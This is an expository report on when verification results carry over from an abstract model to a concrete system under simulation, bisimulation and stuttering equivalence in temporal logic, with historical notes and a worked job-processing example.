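# Property Preservation under Simulation, Bisimulation and Over-Approximating Abstraction

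## Transition systems, temporal logic and the question of transfer

Model checking determines whether a computer system, such as a communication protocol or a circuit design, meets its specification. An engineer describes the system as a set of states with steps between them and writes the requirement as a formula of temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "next". An algorithm then either confirms the formula or reports that it fails, usually with a run that violates it. Often the engineer runs the algorithm on a smaller, abstract model and wants to apply the result to the original, concrete system. Property preservation is the theory of when this is valid, which depends on how closely the model follows the system and on the form of the formula.

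Part of the reason for checking a model instead of the program itself is theoretical. Grumberg's *Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions* starts from the fact that program verification is undecidable. No algorithm can tell, for every program and every specification, whether the program satisfies the specification, and "this program eventually halts" is already a specification. A finite model removes that obstacle, because an algorithm can visit every state and every step. For the temporal logic CTL, Grumberg's *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking* gives a running time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. But a finite model can still be very large. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so thirty on-off variables already give over a billion states, and a finite system may need a smaller model as much as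 an infinite one does.

### Systems, paths and traces

Fix a set AP of labels, the basic facts that can be true or false in a state. A transition system over AP, also known as a Kripke structure, consists of

- a set S of states,
- a set S₀ ⊆ S of initial states,
- a step relation → between states, under which every state has at least one successor,
- a function L that gives each state the set of labels true in it.

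A path is an infinite sequence of states s₀s₁s₂… with sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ for every i. Its trace is the sequence L(s₀)L(s₁)L(s₂)…, which is all that an observer who sees only labels could record. Every state has a successor, so no path gets stuck. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) follows the usual convention of repeating a terminating program's final state forever. Some definitions require S to be finite, but *Generalized Strong Preservation by Abstract Interpretation* (Ranzato and Tapparo) allows it to be infinite, and the running example needs an infinite S.

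The example is a worker that processes jobs. It starts idle. It then takes a job of some length n, where n can be any whole number from 1 upwards, and enters the state busy(n). Its steps are:

- idle → busy(n), for every n ≥ 1
- busy(n) → busy(n−1), for every n ≥ 2
- busy(1) → done, and done → idle
- busy(1) → stopped, and busy(2) → stopped
- stopped → stopped

The fourth line represents a stop request that takes effect only when the job is nearly over. At busy(3) or above, the worker carries on. Each state has exactly one of four labels: idle, busy, done or stopped. Every busy(n) has the label busy, so a formula cannot mention n directly. Ranzato and Tapparo call a system finitely branching when each state has finitely many successors. The worker is not, because idle has infinitely many.

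The abstract model of the worker merges all the states busy(n) into one, leaving four states. Existential abstraction, the standard rule for such mergers, adds a step from one abstract state to another whenever some member of the first has a step to some member of the second.

### CTL* and its fragments

In the early 1980s computer scientists disagreed about whether to reason over single runs or over the whole tree of possible futures. Leslie Lamport had argued that the first approach, linear time, suits concurrent programs better. Emerson and Halpern (1986), in *“Sometimes” and “Not Never” Revisited*, replied that his argument rested on a comparison of two particular systems, and defined a language, CTL*, that contains both. It has path formulas, which are true or false of a path, and state formulas, which are true or false of a state. The temporal operators build path formulas:

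| Operator | Name | Holds of a path when |
|---|---|---|
| X f | next | f holds from the second state on |
| F f | eventually | f holds from some point on the path, possibly the first |
| G f | always | f holds from every point on the path |
| f U g | until | g holds at some point, and f holds at every point before it |
| f R g | release | g holds up to and including the first point where f holds, and for ever if f never does |

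Two quantifiers, A and E, turn path formulas into state formulas. The formula A f holds in a state when f holds on every path from that state, and E f holds when f holds on at least one such path. Labels are also state formulas, and a state formula holds on a path when it holds in the path's first state. "And", "or" and "not" have their usual meanings. A system M satisfies a state formula f, written M ⊨ f, when f holds in every initial state of M.

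CTL and LTL are the two most widely used fragments of CTL*. In CTL, a path quantifier comes directly before every temporal operator, forming pairs such as AG, AF, EX and EF. An LTL formula has a single A at the front and no other quantifier. Many authors omit the A, but Emerson and Halpern include it because someone who verifies a program with a linear-time formula means the formula to hold of all possible futures.

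Neither of the fragments CTL and LTL contains the other. Grumberg's example AG EF reset ("from every reachable state, some continuation leads to a reset") is in CTL and has no equivalent in LTL. The fairness requirement A(GF enabled → GF executed), under which a transition enabled infinitely often is executed infinitely often, is in LTL and has no equivalent in CTL.

For preservation, the distinction between the quantifiers A and E matters more than the one between CTL and LTL. To classify a formula by its quantifiers, one first puts it in negation normal form, where negations apply only to labels. The rules ¬A f = E ¬f, ¬G f = F ¬f, ¬X f = X ¬f, ¬(f U g) = ¬f R ¬g, and their duals push the negations inwards. If the result contains no quantifier except A, the formula belongs to the universal fragment ACTL*; if it contains none except E, it belongs to the existential fragment ECTL*. LTL lies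 inside ACTL*.

A formula that appears to mix universal and existential path quantifiers may be purely universal in negation normal form, because an implication negates its left-hand side. For example, AG(EF done → ¬stopped) contains an E, but its normal form, AG(AG ¬done ∨ ¬stopped), does not.

### Four formulas about the worker

That formula is another way of writing P1, the first of four on which to try out the preservation theorems.

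| | Formula | Meaning | In the concrete worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | AG(stopped → AG ¬done) | after a stop, the worker never finishes a job | true |
| P2 | AG(busy → AF(done ∨ stopped)) | every job comes to an end, finished or stopped | true |
| P3 | AG(busy → EX stopped) | whenever the worker is busy, a stop can take effect at the very next step | false |
| P4 | AG EF stopped | from every reachable state, a stop is still possible sooner or later | true |

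P1 holds because stopped leads only to itself. P2 holds because the count goes down by one at every step, so from busy(n) the worker reaches done or stopped within n steps, although no single bound covers all jobs. P3 fails at busy(3), whose only successor is busy(2). P4 holds because a long job counts down to busy(2), where a stop can take effect, while an idle worker can pick up a job of length 1 and a worker that is done becomes idle. Unlike P3, P4 does not limit how long an operator must wait for a stop to take effect, so it is still true with a job of length one million.

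P4 also shows why exhaustive search is best done on a finite model. The standard algorithm works backwards to find the states that satisfy EF stopped. It starts with the states labelled stopped, adds every state with a step into the current set, and repeats until a round adds nothing new. On the worker, the first round adds busy(1) and busy(2), the second adds busy(3) and idle, and the third adds busy(4) and done. After that, each round adds one more busy(n), so the algorithm never halts. On a finite model it always halts, because it eventually runs out of new states to add.

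In normal form P1 and P2 contain only A, so they are universal. P3 and P4 have an E inside an A and belong to neither the universal nor the existential fragment. P4 also has no linear-time equivalent, which can be shown by the method Emerson and Halpern use to prove the same of EF p. Suppose P4 were equivalent to A f, with no quantifier inside f. P4 holds of the worker, so every path of the worker satisfies f. If the two steps from busy(1) and busy(2) into stopped are deleted, every path of the reduced worker is also a path of the original, so A f still holds. But P4 fails, because stopped can no longer be reached. The same deletion shows that P3 has no linear-time equivalent, if one starts from a variant worker that can stop from every busy(n).

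### Safety and liveness

Lamport also introduced an informal division of requirements into safety properties ("nothing bad happens") and liveness properties ("something good eventually happens"). Alpern and Schneider made the division exact. For them a property is a set P of infinite sequences of states, and a program has the property when all its executions lie in P. (Requirements that compare several runs with one another, known as hyperproperties, are not of this kind.)

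P is a safety property when every sequence σ outside P has a finite prefix σᵢ, consisting of its first i states, such that σᵢβ lies outside P for every infinite continuation β. P is a liveness property when every finite sequence α has an infinite continuation β such that αβ lies in P.

P1 and P2 both have linear-time equivalents, so these definitions apply to them. P1 is a safety property, because a finite run in which done comes after stopped violates it however the run continues. P2 is a liveness property, because any finite run can be extended to one in which the job ends. It has the form "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement", and Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024) point out in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* that no finite trace settles whether a formula of that form holds. The formula fails if the trace continues with requests forever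 and holds if it continues with acknowledgements forever.

Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. "Busy until done" combines a safety property, that the worker does not leave busy before it is done, with a liveness property, that it is eventually done. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let P̄ be the set of sequences whose finite prefixes can all be extended to sequences in P. This is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L consist of P together with everything outside P̄. Then P̄ ∩ L = P. L is a liveness property because every finite sequence has a continuation in L. If some continuation lies in P, it also lies in L. Otherwise, all its continuations lie outside P̄, and so in L.

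Safety and liveness properties also need different kinds of proof. A safety proof relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at every step, while a liveness proof relies on a quantity that cannot decrease for ever, which in the worker is n.

Emerson and Halpern note that the paths of any system given by a step relation are limit closed, meaning that if every finite prefix of an infinite sequence begins some path, the infinite sequence is itself a path. The worker's paths are limit closed, but its traces are not, because of the infinite branching at idle. Idle followed by any finite number of busy labels begins the trace of some run, one with a long enough job. But no run has the trace of idle followed by busy for ever, because the worker fixes n when it takes the job and then counts down. So no finite observation of labels could distinguish the worker from a variant that may also stay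 busy for ever, yet P2 is true of the worker and false of the variant.

P3 and P4 are not sets of traces, so Alpern and Schneider's definitions do not apply to them. Manolios and Trefler (2001), in *Safety and Liveness in Branching Time*, extended the division between safety and liveness to sets of infinite trees, each formed by unrolling all the possible futures of a state. They obtain universal and existential versions of both, and the splitting theorem still holds. Manolios and Trefler (2003), in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, allow a tree to be extended only at its leaves. A property is then universally safe when every tree that violates it has a beginning of finite depth with no extension that satisfies the property, and universally live when every tree of finite depth has an extension that satisfies it.

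Under these definitions, the worker's formula P3 is universally safe. If a tree already contains a busy state and all its successors, and none of those successors is stopped, nothing added further down can make P3 true. P4 is universally live, because a stopped branch can always be attached to each leaf. Safety and universality are therefore different, since P3 is a safety property outside the universal fragment and P2 is a universal formula that is not a safety property.

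### Weak and strong preservation

M denotes the concrete system, and from here on A denotes both its abstract model and the quantifier. The model weakly preserves a set of formulas if, for every f in the set, A ⊨ f implies M ⊨ f. It strongly preserves the set if, for every f in the set, A ⊨ f if and only if M ⊨ f.

Under weak preservation, a failed check on the model does not prove that the system violates the property. The counterexample may be spurious, a run of the model that matches no run of the system. Ranzato and Tapparo value strong preservation because it lets one draw conclusions from negative answers too. Grumberg explains that weak preservation permits much greater reductions in model size, but with a higher risk that the check will be inconclusive.

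Both notions are relative to a set of formulas. A single formula may have the same truth value in the model and the system by chance, and only a preservation theorem justifies relying on this agreement before checking the system. The formulas must also use only labels kept in the model.

Weak preservation of linear-time properties follows from trace inclusion. If every trace of M is also a trace of A, and every trace of A lies in P, then every trace of M lies in P. Extra traces in A can make the check fail even though M satisfies P, but they cannot make it pass when M violates P. Trace inclusion does not preserve existential properties in this way, because the trace that makes E f true in A may not exist in M. Grumberg states the general theorems in terms of steps. Simulation, in which the model matches every step of the system, gives weak preservation for all of ACTL*. Bisimulation, in which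 each matches every step of the other, gives strong preservation for all of CTL*.

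## Simulation and bisimulation, 1971–1990

The practice of matching two systems step by step began with a problem about how programs store data. In a handwritten memo of 1970, which *where simulation came from* (2025) made public, the British computer scientist Robin Milner noted that programmers often store data in an unnatural form to save space or time, while still thinking of it in its natural form. His example is a program that replaces every occurrence of a character in one array with the contents of a second array, so that "foo", "bar" and "o" give "fbarbar". The program is simple, but it is awkward to state what it should do directly in terms of arrays. Milner therefore compared it with an "ideal" program over strings, which the programmer had in mind but never wrote. If the real program simulates the ideal one and the ideal one is totally correct (it always halts, with the right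 output), then the real one is totally correct too. This is an early form of property preservation, with the ideal program as the abstract model.

Milner (1971), in *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, published the idea in a more general form. In the paper, simulation is a quasi-ordering, meaning that every program simulates itself, and if one program simulates a second and the second simulates a third, then the first simulates the third. Programs that simulate each other are equivalent, and each equivalence class approximates the algorithm that its members carry out. To prove a simulation, one lists the pairs of corresponding states and checks each pair separately, looking only one step ahead. Milner compared this technique to Floyd's, in which one attaches a condition to each point of a program and checks that every step respects the conditions. Davide Sangiorgi's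 2009 history of the subject, which the 2025 post quotes at length, calls Milner's technique perhaps the most important contribution of Milner's early papers.

### The two definitions

For transition systems M and A over the same labels, a simulation is a set H of pairs (s, a), with s a state of M and a a state of A, such that

1. for every initial state s of M there is an initial state a of A with (s, a) in H;
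2. if (s, a) is in H, then L(s) = L(a);
3. if (s, a) is in H and s → t, then there is a step a → b with (t, b) in H.

If such a set exists, A simulates M, written M ⪯ A. The worker and its four-state model meet all three clauses when H pairs each state with the merged state that contains it. For example, the model matches busy(7) → busy(6) with its step from busy to busy.

The verb "simulate" has changed direction since Milner, who wrote that the real program simulated the ideal one. Park, in *Concurrency and Automata on Infinite Sequences* (1981), also wrote that M simulates M′ when M′ can match every step of M. In today's usage, M′ simulates M.

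Park's subject was fair concurrency, and he needed a way to prove that two automata accept the same sequences. He credited the notion of simulation to Milner and the closely related "weak homomorphism" to Abraham Ginzburg's book on automata theory. His own addition was to require a single relation to work in both directions. For transition systems, a bisimulation between M and M′ is a set B of pairs such that

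1. every initial state of M forms a pair in B with some initial state of M′, and every initial state of M′ with some initial state of M;
2. if (s, s′) is in B, then L(s) = L(s′);
3. if (s, s′) is in B and s → t, then there is a step s′ → t′ with (t, t′) in B;
4. if (s, s′) is in B and s′ → t′, then there is a step s → t with (t, t′) in B.

Two states are bisimilar if they form a pair in some set of pairs that meets clauses 2 to 4. The union of all such sets also meets these clauses, so there is a largest one, called bisimilarity. Within a single system it is an equivalence relation. According to Sangiorgi's *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction* (2011), modal logicians and set theorists discovered bisimulation at roughly the same time as computer scientists.

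Park's automata also had conditions on which states a run visits infinitely often, and to handle these he added a clause to the definition of simulation about the sets of pairs through which a run can cycle. With that clause, simulation is no longer transitive. Park gave automata M₁, M₂ and M₃ with a simulation from M₁ to M₂ and one from M₂ to M₃ but none from M₁ to M₃, and left fixing this as an open problem. The transition systems in this report do not need the clause, because every infinite sequence of steps counts as a path.

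### Simulation in both directions without bisimulation

Milner's 1971 equivalence, simulation in both directions, is weaker than bisimilarity. Let U be a worker that takes only jobs of length 1. Its steps are idle → busy, busy → done, busy → stopped, done → idle and stopped → stopped. Let V be U with an extra state busy′, also labelled busy, and the extra steps idle → busy′ and busy′ → done. A stop request has no effect at busy′.

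V simulates U because it contains a copy of U. U also simulates V. If busy and busy′ in V are both paired with busy in U, every step of V has a match, since U can also go from busy to done.

But U and V are not bisimilar. Any bisimulation pairs the two idle states. V can step to busy′, which U can match only by stepping to busy, so the bisimulation must also pair busy′ with busy. From busy, U can step to stopped, and V cannot match this from busy′. The two simulations can still exist because they are different relations, and the one from U to V never pairs busy with busy′.

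The formula P3, AG(busy → EX stopped), is true of U and false of V. No linear-time formula distinguishes them, because U and V simulate each other and so have the same traces. Checking that an operator can stop the worker at any moment therefore requires a branching-time formula.

### Simulation and trace inclusion

If A simulates M, then every trace of M is a trace of A, since A can follow any path of M step by step. Park proved the corresponding fact for automata. He also proved a partial converse: if a deterministic automaton accepts every sequence that another automaton accepts, then it simulates the other.

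The converse fails without determinism. Let T be a worker with two states, b₁ and b₂, both labelled busy, and the steps idle → b₁, idle → b₂, b₁ → done and b₂ → stopped, with done and stopped as in U. T and U have the same traces, but T does not simulate U. When U steps to busy, T must step to b₁ or b₂. From b₁ it cannot match U's step to stopped, and from b₂ it cannot match U's step to done.

Trace inclusion is often the property of interest, but simulation is much faster to check on finite systems. The algorithm for finding the largest simulation starts with all pairs (s, a) that have equal labels. It repeatedly deletes any pair where s has a step that a cannot match using the remaining pairs, until no more can be deleted. This takes polynomial time because the number of pairs is at most the product of the two state counts. The last step is to check that every initial state s is still paired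 with an initial state a.

No such pairwise method works for trace inclusion. After reading part of a trace of M, a checker must track every state that A could have reached with the same labels, and if A has k states, there are up to 2ᵏ such sets. Trace inclusion is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory, and no one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. A successful simulation check proves trace inclusion, but a failed one, as with T and U, does not disprove it.

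### Bisimilar states satisfy the same CTL* formulas

In 1983 Joseph Sifakis studied preservation for a whole logic at once. He considered two transition systems connected by a homomorphism, a map from the states of one to the states of the other that respects steps. He asked which functions from sets of states of the first system to sets of states of the second preserve the properties expressed by the logic's formulas, for every pair of systems connected by a homomorphism of a given type. If a homomorphism h also respects labels and initial states, the pairs (s, h(s)) form a simulation.

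Bisimulation preserves all CTL* properties. Browne, Clarke and Grümberg (1988) prove this by extending the relation from states to paths and then using induction on the formula.

**Path lifting.** Let B be a bisimulation with (s₀, s₀′) in B, and let s₀s₁s₂… be a path. Then there is a path s₀′s₁′s₂′… with (sᵢ, sᵢ′) in B for every i. Suppose this path has been built as far as sᵢ′. Since (sᵢ, sᵢ′) is in B and sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁, clause 3 gives a step from sᵢ′ to some state that B pairs with sᵢ₊₁. That state becomes sᵢ₊₁′, and the construction continues from there. Clause 4 lifts paths in the other direction. Two paths correspond if they match in this way, and their tails from any position i onwards then correspond too.

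Induction on the formula shows that a state formula has the same truth value in s and s′ whenever (s, s′) is in B, and that a path formula has the same truth value on corresponding paths π and π′.

- For a label, clause 2 gives the result.
- For ¬f and f ∨ g, it follows at once from the claim for f and g.
- For E f, suppose s satisfies E f. Then f holds on some path π from s. Lift π to a corresponding path π′ from s′. By the induction hypothesis f holds on π′, so s′ satisfies E f. The other direction uses clause 4.
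- For a state formula read as a path formula, compare the first states of π and π′, which B pairs.
- For X f, the tails from the second state correspond, so f holds on both or on neither.
- For f U g, suppose g holds from position k of π and f from every earlier position. Each tail of π corresponds to the tail of π′ from the same position, so the same k works for π′.

The remaining operators reduce to these because F f is equivalent to true U f, and the negation rules give G, R and A. By clause 1, bisimilar systems therefore satisfy the same CTL* formulas, so a bisimilar model strongly preserves all of CTL*. Neither system has to be finite.

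If the relation is a simulation rather than a bisimulation, paths lift only from M to A. The cases of negation and E f then hold in only one direction, which leaves weak preservation of the universal fragment. Only the case of X f requires the two paths to move in lockstep, so stuttering relations, which let one system take several steps while the other takes one, preserve formulas without X.

### Does agreement on formulas imply bisimilarity?

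Matthew Hennessy and Milner answered the converse question in 1985, using a logic smaller than CTL. In its version for labelled states, formulas are built from labels, "not", "and", and EX. By the Hennessy–Milner theorem, if every state has finitely many successors, two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas of this logic.

One direction is a special case of the CTL* proof. For the other, it is enough to show that the relation "satisfies the same formulas" meets clauses 2 to 4. Clause 2 is immediate, since labels are formulas. Suppose clause 3 fails, so that s and s′ agree on all formulas and s → t, but no successor of s′ agrees with t on all formulas. Let t₁′, …, tₖ′ be the successors of s′. For each i, choose a formula fᵢ that is true in t and false in tᵢ′. Then EX(f₁ ∧ … ∧ fₖ) is true in s and false in s′, which contradicts their agreement on all formulas. Clause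 4 follows in the same way. The proof needs finite branching because the conjunction has to be finite.

Without finite branching, states that satisfy the same Hennessy–Milner formulas need not be bisimilar, as the worker shows. A variant that can also stay busy for ever has an additional state busy(∞), with the steps idle → busy(∞) and busy(∞) → busy(∞). A formula with at most k nested EX operators cannot distinguish busy(∞) from busy(n) once n is at least k + 2, because neither state can reach a stop within the k steps that the formula covers. So the two idle states satisfy the same Hennessy–Milner formulas. But they are not bisimilar, because the original worker has no single busy(n) that can match busy(∞) for ever. P2 distinguishes them because AF is not limited to a fixed number of steps.

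This gap contributed to the discovery of bisimulation. Milner's 1980 book *A Calculus of Communicating Systems* defined its equivalence in levels, each comparing processes one step further than the last. According to a recollection on the slides *Robin Milner, 1934-2010* (2011), Park was staying at Milner's house and reading the book when he came down to breakfast and objected that this equivalence was not a maximal fixed point, the largest relation that the step-matching clauses leave unchanged. The two idle states illustrate the objection because they agree at every finite level, but the limit of the levels does not satisfy the step-matching clauses. Bisimilarity is defined as the maximal fixed point.

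Browne and colleagues also define their equivalence in levels. E₀ relates states with the same labels, and Eₙ₊₁ relates states with the same labels if each can match the other's steps up to Eₙ. On a finite system the levels can shrink only finitely often, so from some level on they stay the same, and that final level is bisimilarity. They use it to prove that, for finite systems, the following three conditions are equivalent:

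- M and M′ are bisimilar.
- M and M′ satisfy the same CTL formulas.
- M and M′ satisfy the same CTL* formulas.

The theorem is consistent with the fact that CTL* can express fairness and CTL cannot. Expressing a property requires one formula that works for all systems, whereas the theorem concerns two given systems. If a fairness formula is true of one and false of the other, some CTL formula also separates them, but another pair may need a different CTL formula.

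The proof constructs, for every finite system, a single CTL formula that holds only of systems bisimilar to it. V shows how the construction works. Its two busy states have the same label, but looking one step ahead separates them:

- C(busy) = busy ∧ EX done ∧ EX stopped ∧ AX(done ∨ stopped)
- C(busy′) = busy ∧ EX done ∧ AX done

The other three states have similar descriptions, though their labels would already be enough to identify them. The formula for V says that C(idle) holds initially, and that in every reachable state the right descriptions hold one step later. For idle this second part reads

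AG(C(idle) → EX C(busy) ∧ EX C(busy′) ∧ AX(C(busy) ∨ C(busy′))).

If a system satisfies the whole formula, then pairing each state s of V with the reachable states where C(s) holds gives a bisimulation. The descriptions may need to cover more steps in a larger system, but for each finite system some fixed depth is enough.

### Partition refinement

To compute bisimilarity on a finite system, an algorithm starts with a partition of the states that is too coarse and splits it until it is stable.

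1. Put two states in the same block exactly when they have the same labels.
2. Pick a block C. Split every block into the states that have a successor in C and the states that do not.
3. Repeat step 2 with other blocks, including newly created ones, until no block C splits anything.

The algorithm never separates bisimilar states. If two bisimilar states share a block and one has a step into C, the other has a step to a bisimilar successor, which is also in C because no earlier split has separated the two successors. When the algorithm halts, all states in a block have steps into the same blocks, so the partition is a bisimulation, and it is the coarsest one because no bisimilar states were separated. For a worker that takes jobs of length at most 4, the busy states split as follows.

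| Splitting against | Blocks of busy states |
|---|---|
| (labels only) | {1, 2, 3, 4} |
| stopped | {1, 2}, {3, 4} |
| done | {1}, {2}, {3, 4} |
| {2} | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} |

Paris Kanellakis and Scott Smolka gave an algorithm of this kind that runs in time O(mn) for a system with n states and m steps. Intuitively, one pass over all the steps takes O(m) time, and there can be at most n − 1 splits. In 1987 Robert Paige and Robert Tarjan reduced the time to O(m log n). Suppose their algorithm has already split every block against a set of states C, and C then breaks into two parts. The algorithm examines only the steps into the smaller part. It keeps a count of each state's steps into C, and comparing this with the number of the state's steps into the smaller part shows whether the state has successors in the smaller part, the larger part or both. Each time the algorithm re-examines the steps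 into a state, that state lies in a part at most half as large as before, so it examines them at most about log₂ n times.

Merging each final block into one state gives the bisimulation quotient. The steps between merged states follow the rule of existential abstraction, which adds no new behaviour here because if one state has a step into a given block, so does every other state in its own block. Ranzato and Tapparo state the same condition in terms of sets, where a partition is a bisimulation exactly when the predecessors of any union of blocks form a union of blocks. They also describe Paige and Tarjan's algorithm as computing the smallest abstract state space on which a model can strongly preserve CTL.

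The reduction can be large. Suppose the worker also stored the name of the customer who sent each job, and the name affected no step and no label. States that differ only in the name are bisimilar, so the quotient merges them, and a CTL* formula holds in the quotient exactly when it holds in the original model.

### The worker has no finite bisimulation quotient

The job length n cannot be dropped in the same way. Define a sequence of formulas by

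- ψ₁ = busy ∧ EX done,
- ψₙ₊₁ = busy ∧ EX ψₙ.

The formula ψₙ means that the worker can stay busy for exactly n states, counting the present one, and then be done. From busy(k), the worker can reach done without leaving busy first only by counting down through k busy states. So ψₙ is true in busy(n) and false in every other busy(k). By the preservation theorem, no two of the states busy(1), busy(2), busy(3), … are bisimilar.

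No finite system is bisimilar to the worker, whether it is built by merging states or in some other way. Suppose one were. By path lifting, the bisimulation would pair every busy(n) with a state of the finite system. Since there are infinitely many states busy(n), it would pair two of them, busy(j) and busy(k), with the same state a. Both would then satisfy the same formulas as a, which is impossible because ψⱼ is true in busy(j) and false in busy(k).

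Capping the job length makes the system finite but does not shrink the quotient. If the longest job has length one million, partition refinement returns one million busy blocks. A smaller model therefore cannot preserve all CTL* formulas. The formula ψₙ, which counts steps with X, distinguishes job lengths that do not appear in P1 to P4.

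## Stuttering and temporal logic without the next-time operator, 1983–2020

The formulas ψₙ, which rule out a finite bisimulation quotient of the worker, count steps. In *What Good Is Temporal Logic?* (1983), Lamport argued that a specification should not count steps, because their number depends on how finely one describes the system.

In *Verification and Specification of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (1993) traces the idea of stuttering to a puzzle from the late 1970s. A programmer thinks of x := x + 1 as one step, but the machine takes three: it loads x, adds 1 and stores the result. The machine code is a correct implementation, yet the two programs do not match step by step. His other example is a clock that displays hours and minutes and runs through 11:23, 11:24, 11:25. A clock that also displays seconds should satisfy the same specification. With the seconds covered, it shows 11:23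 many times in a row before 11:24, so the specification has to allow steps in which nothing changes, called stuttering steps.

Lamport (2018), in *Stuttering Steps*, compared a run to a video of the system. A higher frame rate shows the same state on more frames, but the result is still a valid video of the same system, so it should satisfy the specification. He also thought it strange to require a clock's minute display to change at every step, since this amounts to saying that no clock in the universe displays seconds. Lamport (2019), in *Advanced Topics*, added that he knew of no state-based formalism except his own, TLA, that allowed stuttering in every specification. The results below take the milder approach of leaving the systems unchanged and restricting the formulas.

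### Stutter-equivalent traces

Two traces are stutter-equivalent if both can be cut into finite, non-empty blocks so that the i-th block of each consists of the same label (or set of labels, if states carry several), repeated any number of times. For example, a worker that repeats jobs of length 3 for ever and one that repeats jobs of length 1 have stutter-equivalent traces. But a trace that is idle and then busy for ever is not stutter-equivalent to any trace in which the job ends, because only finitely many blocks can come before the end of the job, and finitely many finite blocks cannot cover an infinite busy period.

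An LTL formula without X has the same truth value on stutter-equivalent traces σ and τ. The proof is by induction on the formula, and only f U g needs an argument. Suppose g holds at position k of σ, in the i-th block, and f holds at every earlier position. The tail of σ from k is stutter-equivalent to the tail of τ from the start of its i-th block, so g holds there too. Every earlier position of τ lies in an earlier block, say the j-th. The tail of τ from that position is stutter-equivalent to the tail of σ from the start of its j-th block. That start comes before k, so f holds at both positions. The result can fail for formulas with X, since X busy is true of a trace that begins busy, busy, done and false of one that begins busy, done.

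Peled and Wilke proved the converse in *Stutter-invariant temporal properties are expressible without the next-time operator* (1997). If stuttering never changes the truth value of an LTL formula, the formula has an equivalent without X. A formula can contain X and still be unaffected by stuttering. For instance, F(busy ∧ X done) holds when the worker at some point goes directly from busy to done, and F(busy ∧ (busy U done)) holds in the same cases.

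The proof replaces the X operators one at a time, starting with the innermost. It is enough to get the replacement right on traces without finite repetitions, because every trace is stutter-equivalent to one of these. On such a trace, either the next label differs from the present one or the present one lasts for ever. Let a and b range over the possible labels of a state, and let f′ be the formula already found for f. Then X f is equivalent on these traces to

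(f′ ∧ ⋁ₐ G a) ∨ ⋁_{a≠b} (a ∧ (a U (b ∧ f′))).

The left part covers a trace whose label never changes again. In the right part, a holds until the label changes to b, and on a trace without repetitions this happens at the very next state. The final formula therefore agrees with the original on all traces without repetitions. Stuttering doesn't change the truth value of either formula, so they agree on every trace.

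Merz (2026), in *Stuttering Equivalence and Stuttering Invariance*, checked the theorem with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and found that the published formula was missing the "a ∧" before the until. Without it, the until can hold immediately because its right-hand side is already true. For example, on a trace that begins done, idle, busy, X done is false in the first state but busy U done is true. Peled and Wilke acknowledged the error, which is easy to correct and does not affect the theorem. Apparently nobody had noticed it since 1996, although more than a hundred papers had cited their work.

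The translation is more useful in theory than in practice. Etessami pointed out in *A Note on a Question of Peled and Wilke Regarding Stutter-Invariant LTL* (2000) that it can make a formula exponentially larger. Deciding whether a formula with X is stutter-invariant is PSPACE-complete, whereas checking whether a formula contains X is trivial. Stutter invariance matters in model checking with partial-order reduction, which explores only some of the orders in which independent processes can take their steps, because the reduction is sound only for stutter-invariant properties.

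### Stutter bisimulation and divergence

P4 has no linear-time equivalent, so to preserve it one needs a relation between states. A stutter bisimulation is an equivalence relation R on the states of a system such that, whenever (s, t) is in R,

1. L(s) = L(t);
2. if s → s′, then either (s′, t) is in R, or there is a finite path t = u₀ → u₁ → … → uₘ → t′, with m ≥ 0, such that every uᵢ is related to s, and t′ is related to s′.

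The second clause lets t stay where it is when s takes a step inside its own class, and lets t take several steps inside the class before leaving it. To compare two systems, one places them side by side as a single system and checks whether R relates their initial states.

This definition ignores divergence. Let K have two states, p labelled busy and q labelled done, with the steps p → q and q → q. Let K′ be K with the additional step p → p. The relation that pairs states with equal labels is a stutter bisimulation, since K can match the new step by staying at p. But AF done holds at p in K and not in K′, where a run can stay at p forever.

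A stutter bisimulation is divergence-sensitive if it also satisfies a third clause:

3. if (s, t) is in R and some infinite path from s stays in the class of s for ever, then so does some infinite path from t.

The relation between K and K′ fails this clause.

Browne and colleagues defined stuttering equivalence by matching paths. Each path from one state must have a matching path from the other, and it must be possible to cut both into finite, non-empty blocks so that states in corresponding blocks are equivalent. The definition is divergence-sensitive because a path that stutters forever can only match another that does the same. They proved that equivalent states satisfy the same CTL* formulas without X. The proof follows the one for strong bisimulation, except that paths correspond block by block instead of step by step, and the until case uses the argument given above for traces. Conversely,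 they proved that if two finite systems are not equivalent, some formula of CTL without X is true of one and false of the other.

In 1989 Rob van Glabbeek and Peter Weijland introduced branching bisimulation, a similar notion for systems whose steps are labelled with actions, one of which, τ, stands for an internal step that no observer sees. Clause 2 is the same, except that the steps inside the class must be τ-steps and the final step must carry the same action as the step it matches. Milner's older weak bisimulation also skips τ-steps, but it does not require the states passed on the way to be related to s. Rocco De Nicola and Frits Vaandrager connected the two settings by studying systems with labels on both states and steps. They showed that branching bisimulation corresponds to CTL* without X when the quantifiers A and E range over finite paths as well as infinite ones. Under that reading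 AF done is false of K too, since the path that consists of p alone never reaches done. The formula therefore no longer distinguishes K from K′, which is expected because branching bisimulation ignores divergence.

### The four-state quotient of the worker

On the worker, the relation "has the same label" is a stutter bisimulation. Only the busy class has more than one state. When one busy state counts down to another, any other busy state can match the step by not moving. When a busy state steps to done or stopped, any busy(n) can count down to busy(1) and take the same step from there. The relation is also divergence-sensitive, because no busy(n) can stay busy forever.

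The quotient therefore has four states. Steps between different classes follow the rule of existential abstraction. A class gets a loop only if its states can stay in it forever, so stopped has a loop and busy has none. The result is the system U, the worker that takes only jobs of length 1. The block-by-block proof also works for infinite systems, so the worker and U satisfy the same CTL* formulas without X, even though the worker has no finite quotient under strong bisimulation.

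| | Worker | Quotient | Quotient with a loop added on busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | true | true | true |
| P2 | true | true | false |
| P3 | false | true | true |
| P4 | true | true | true |

P3 contains EX, so the theorem does not cover it, and the quotient gives the wrong answer. P1 and P4 are preserved even with the loop. One can write both using only negation, "and" and EF, and the truth of an EF formula depends on finite paths, which an ordinary stutter bisimulation matches. Of the four, only P2 needs divergence-sensitivity.

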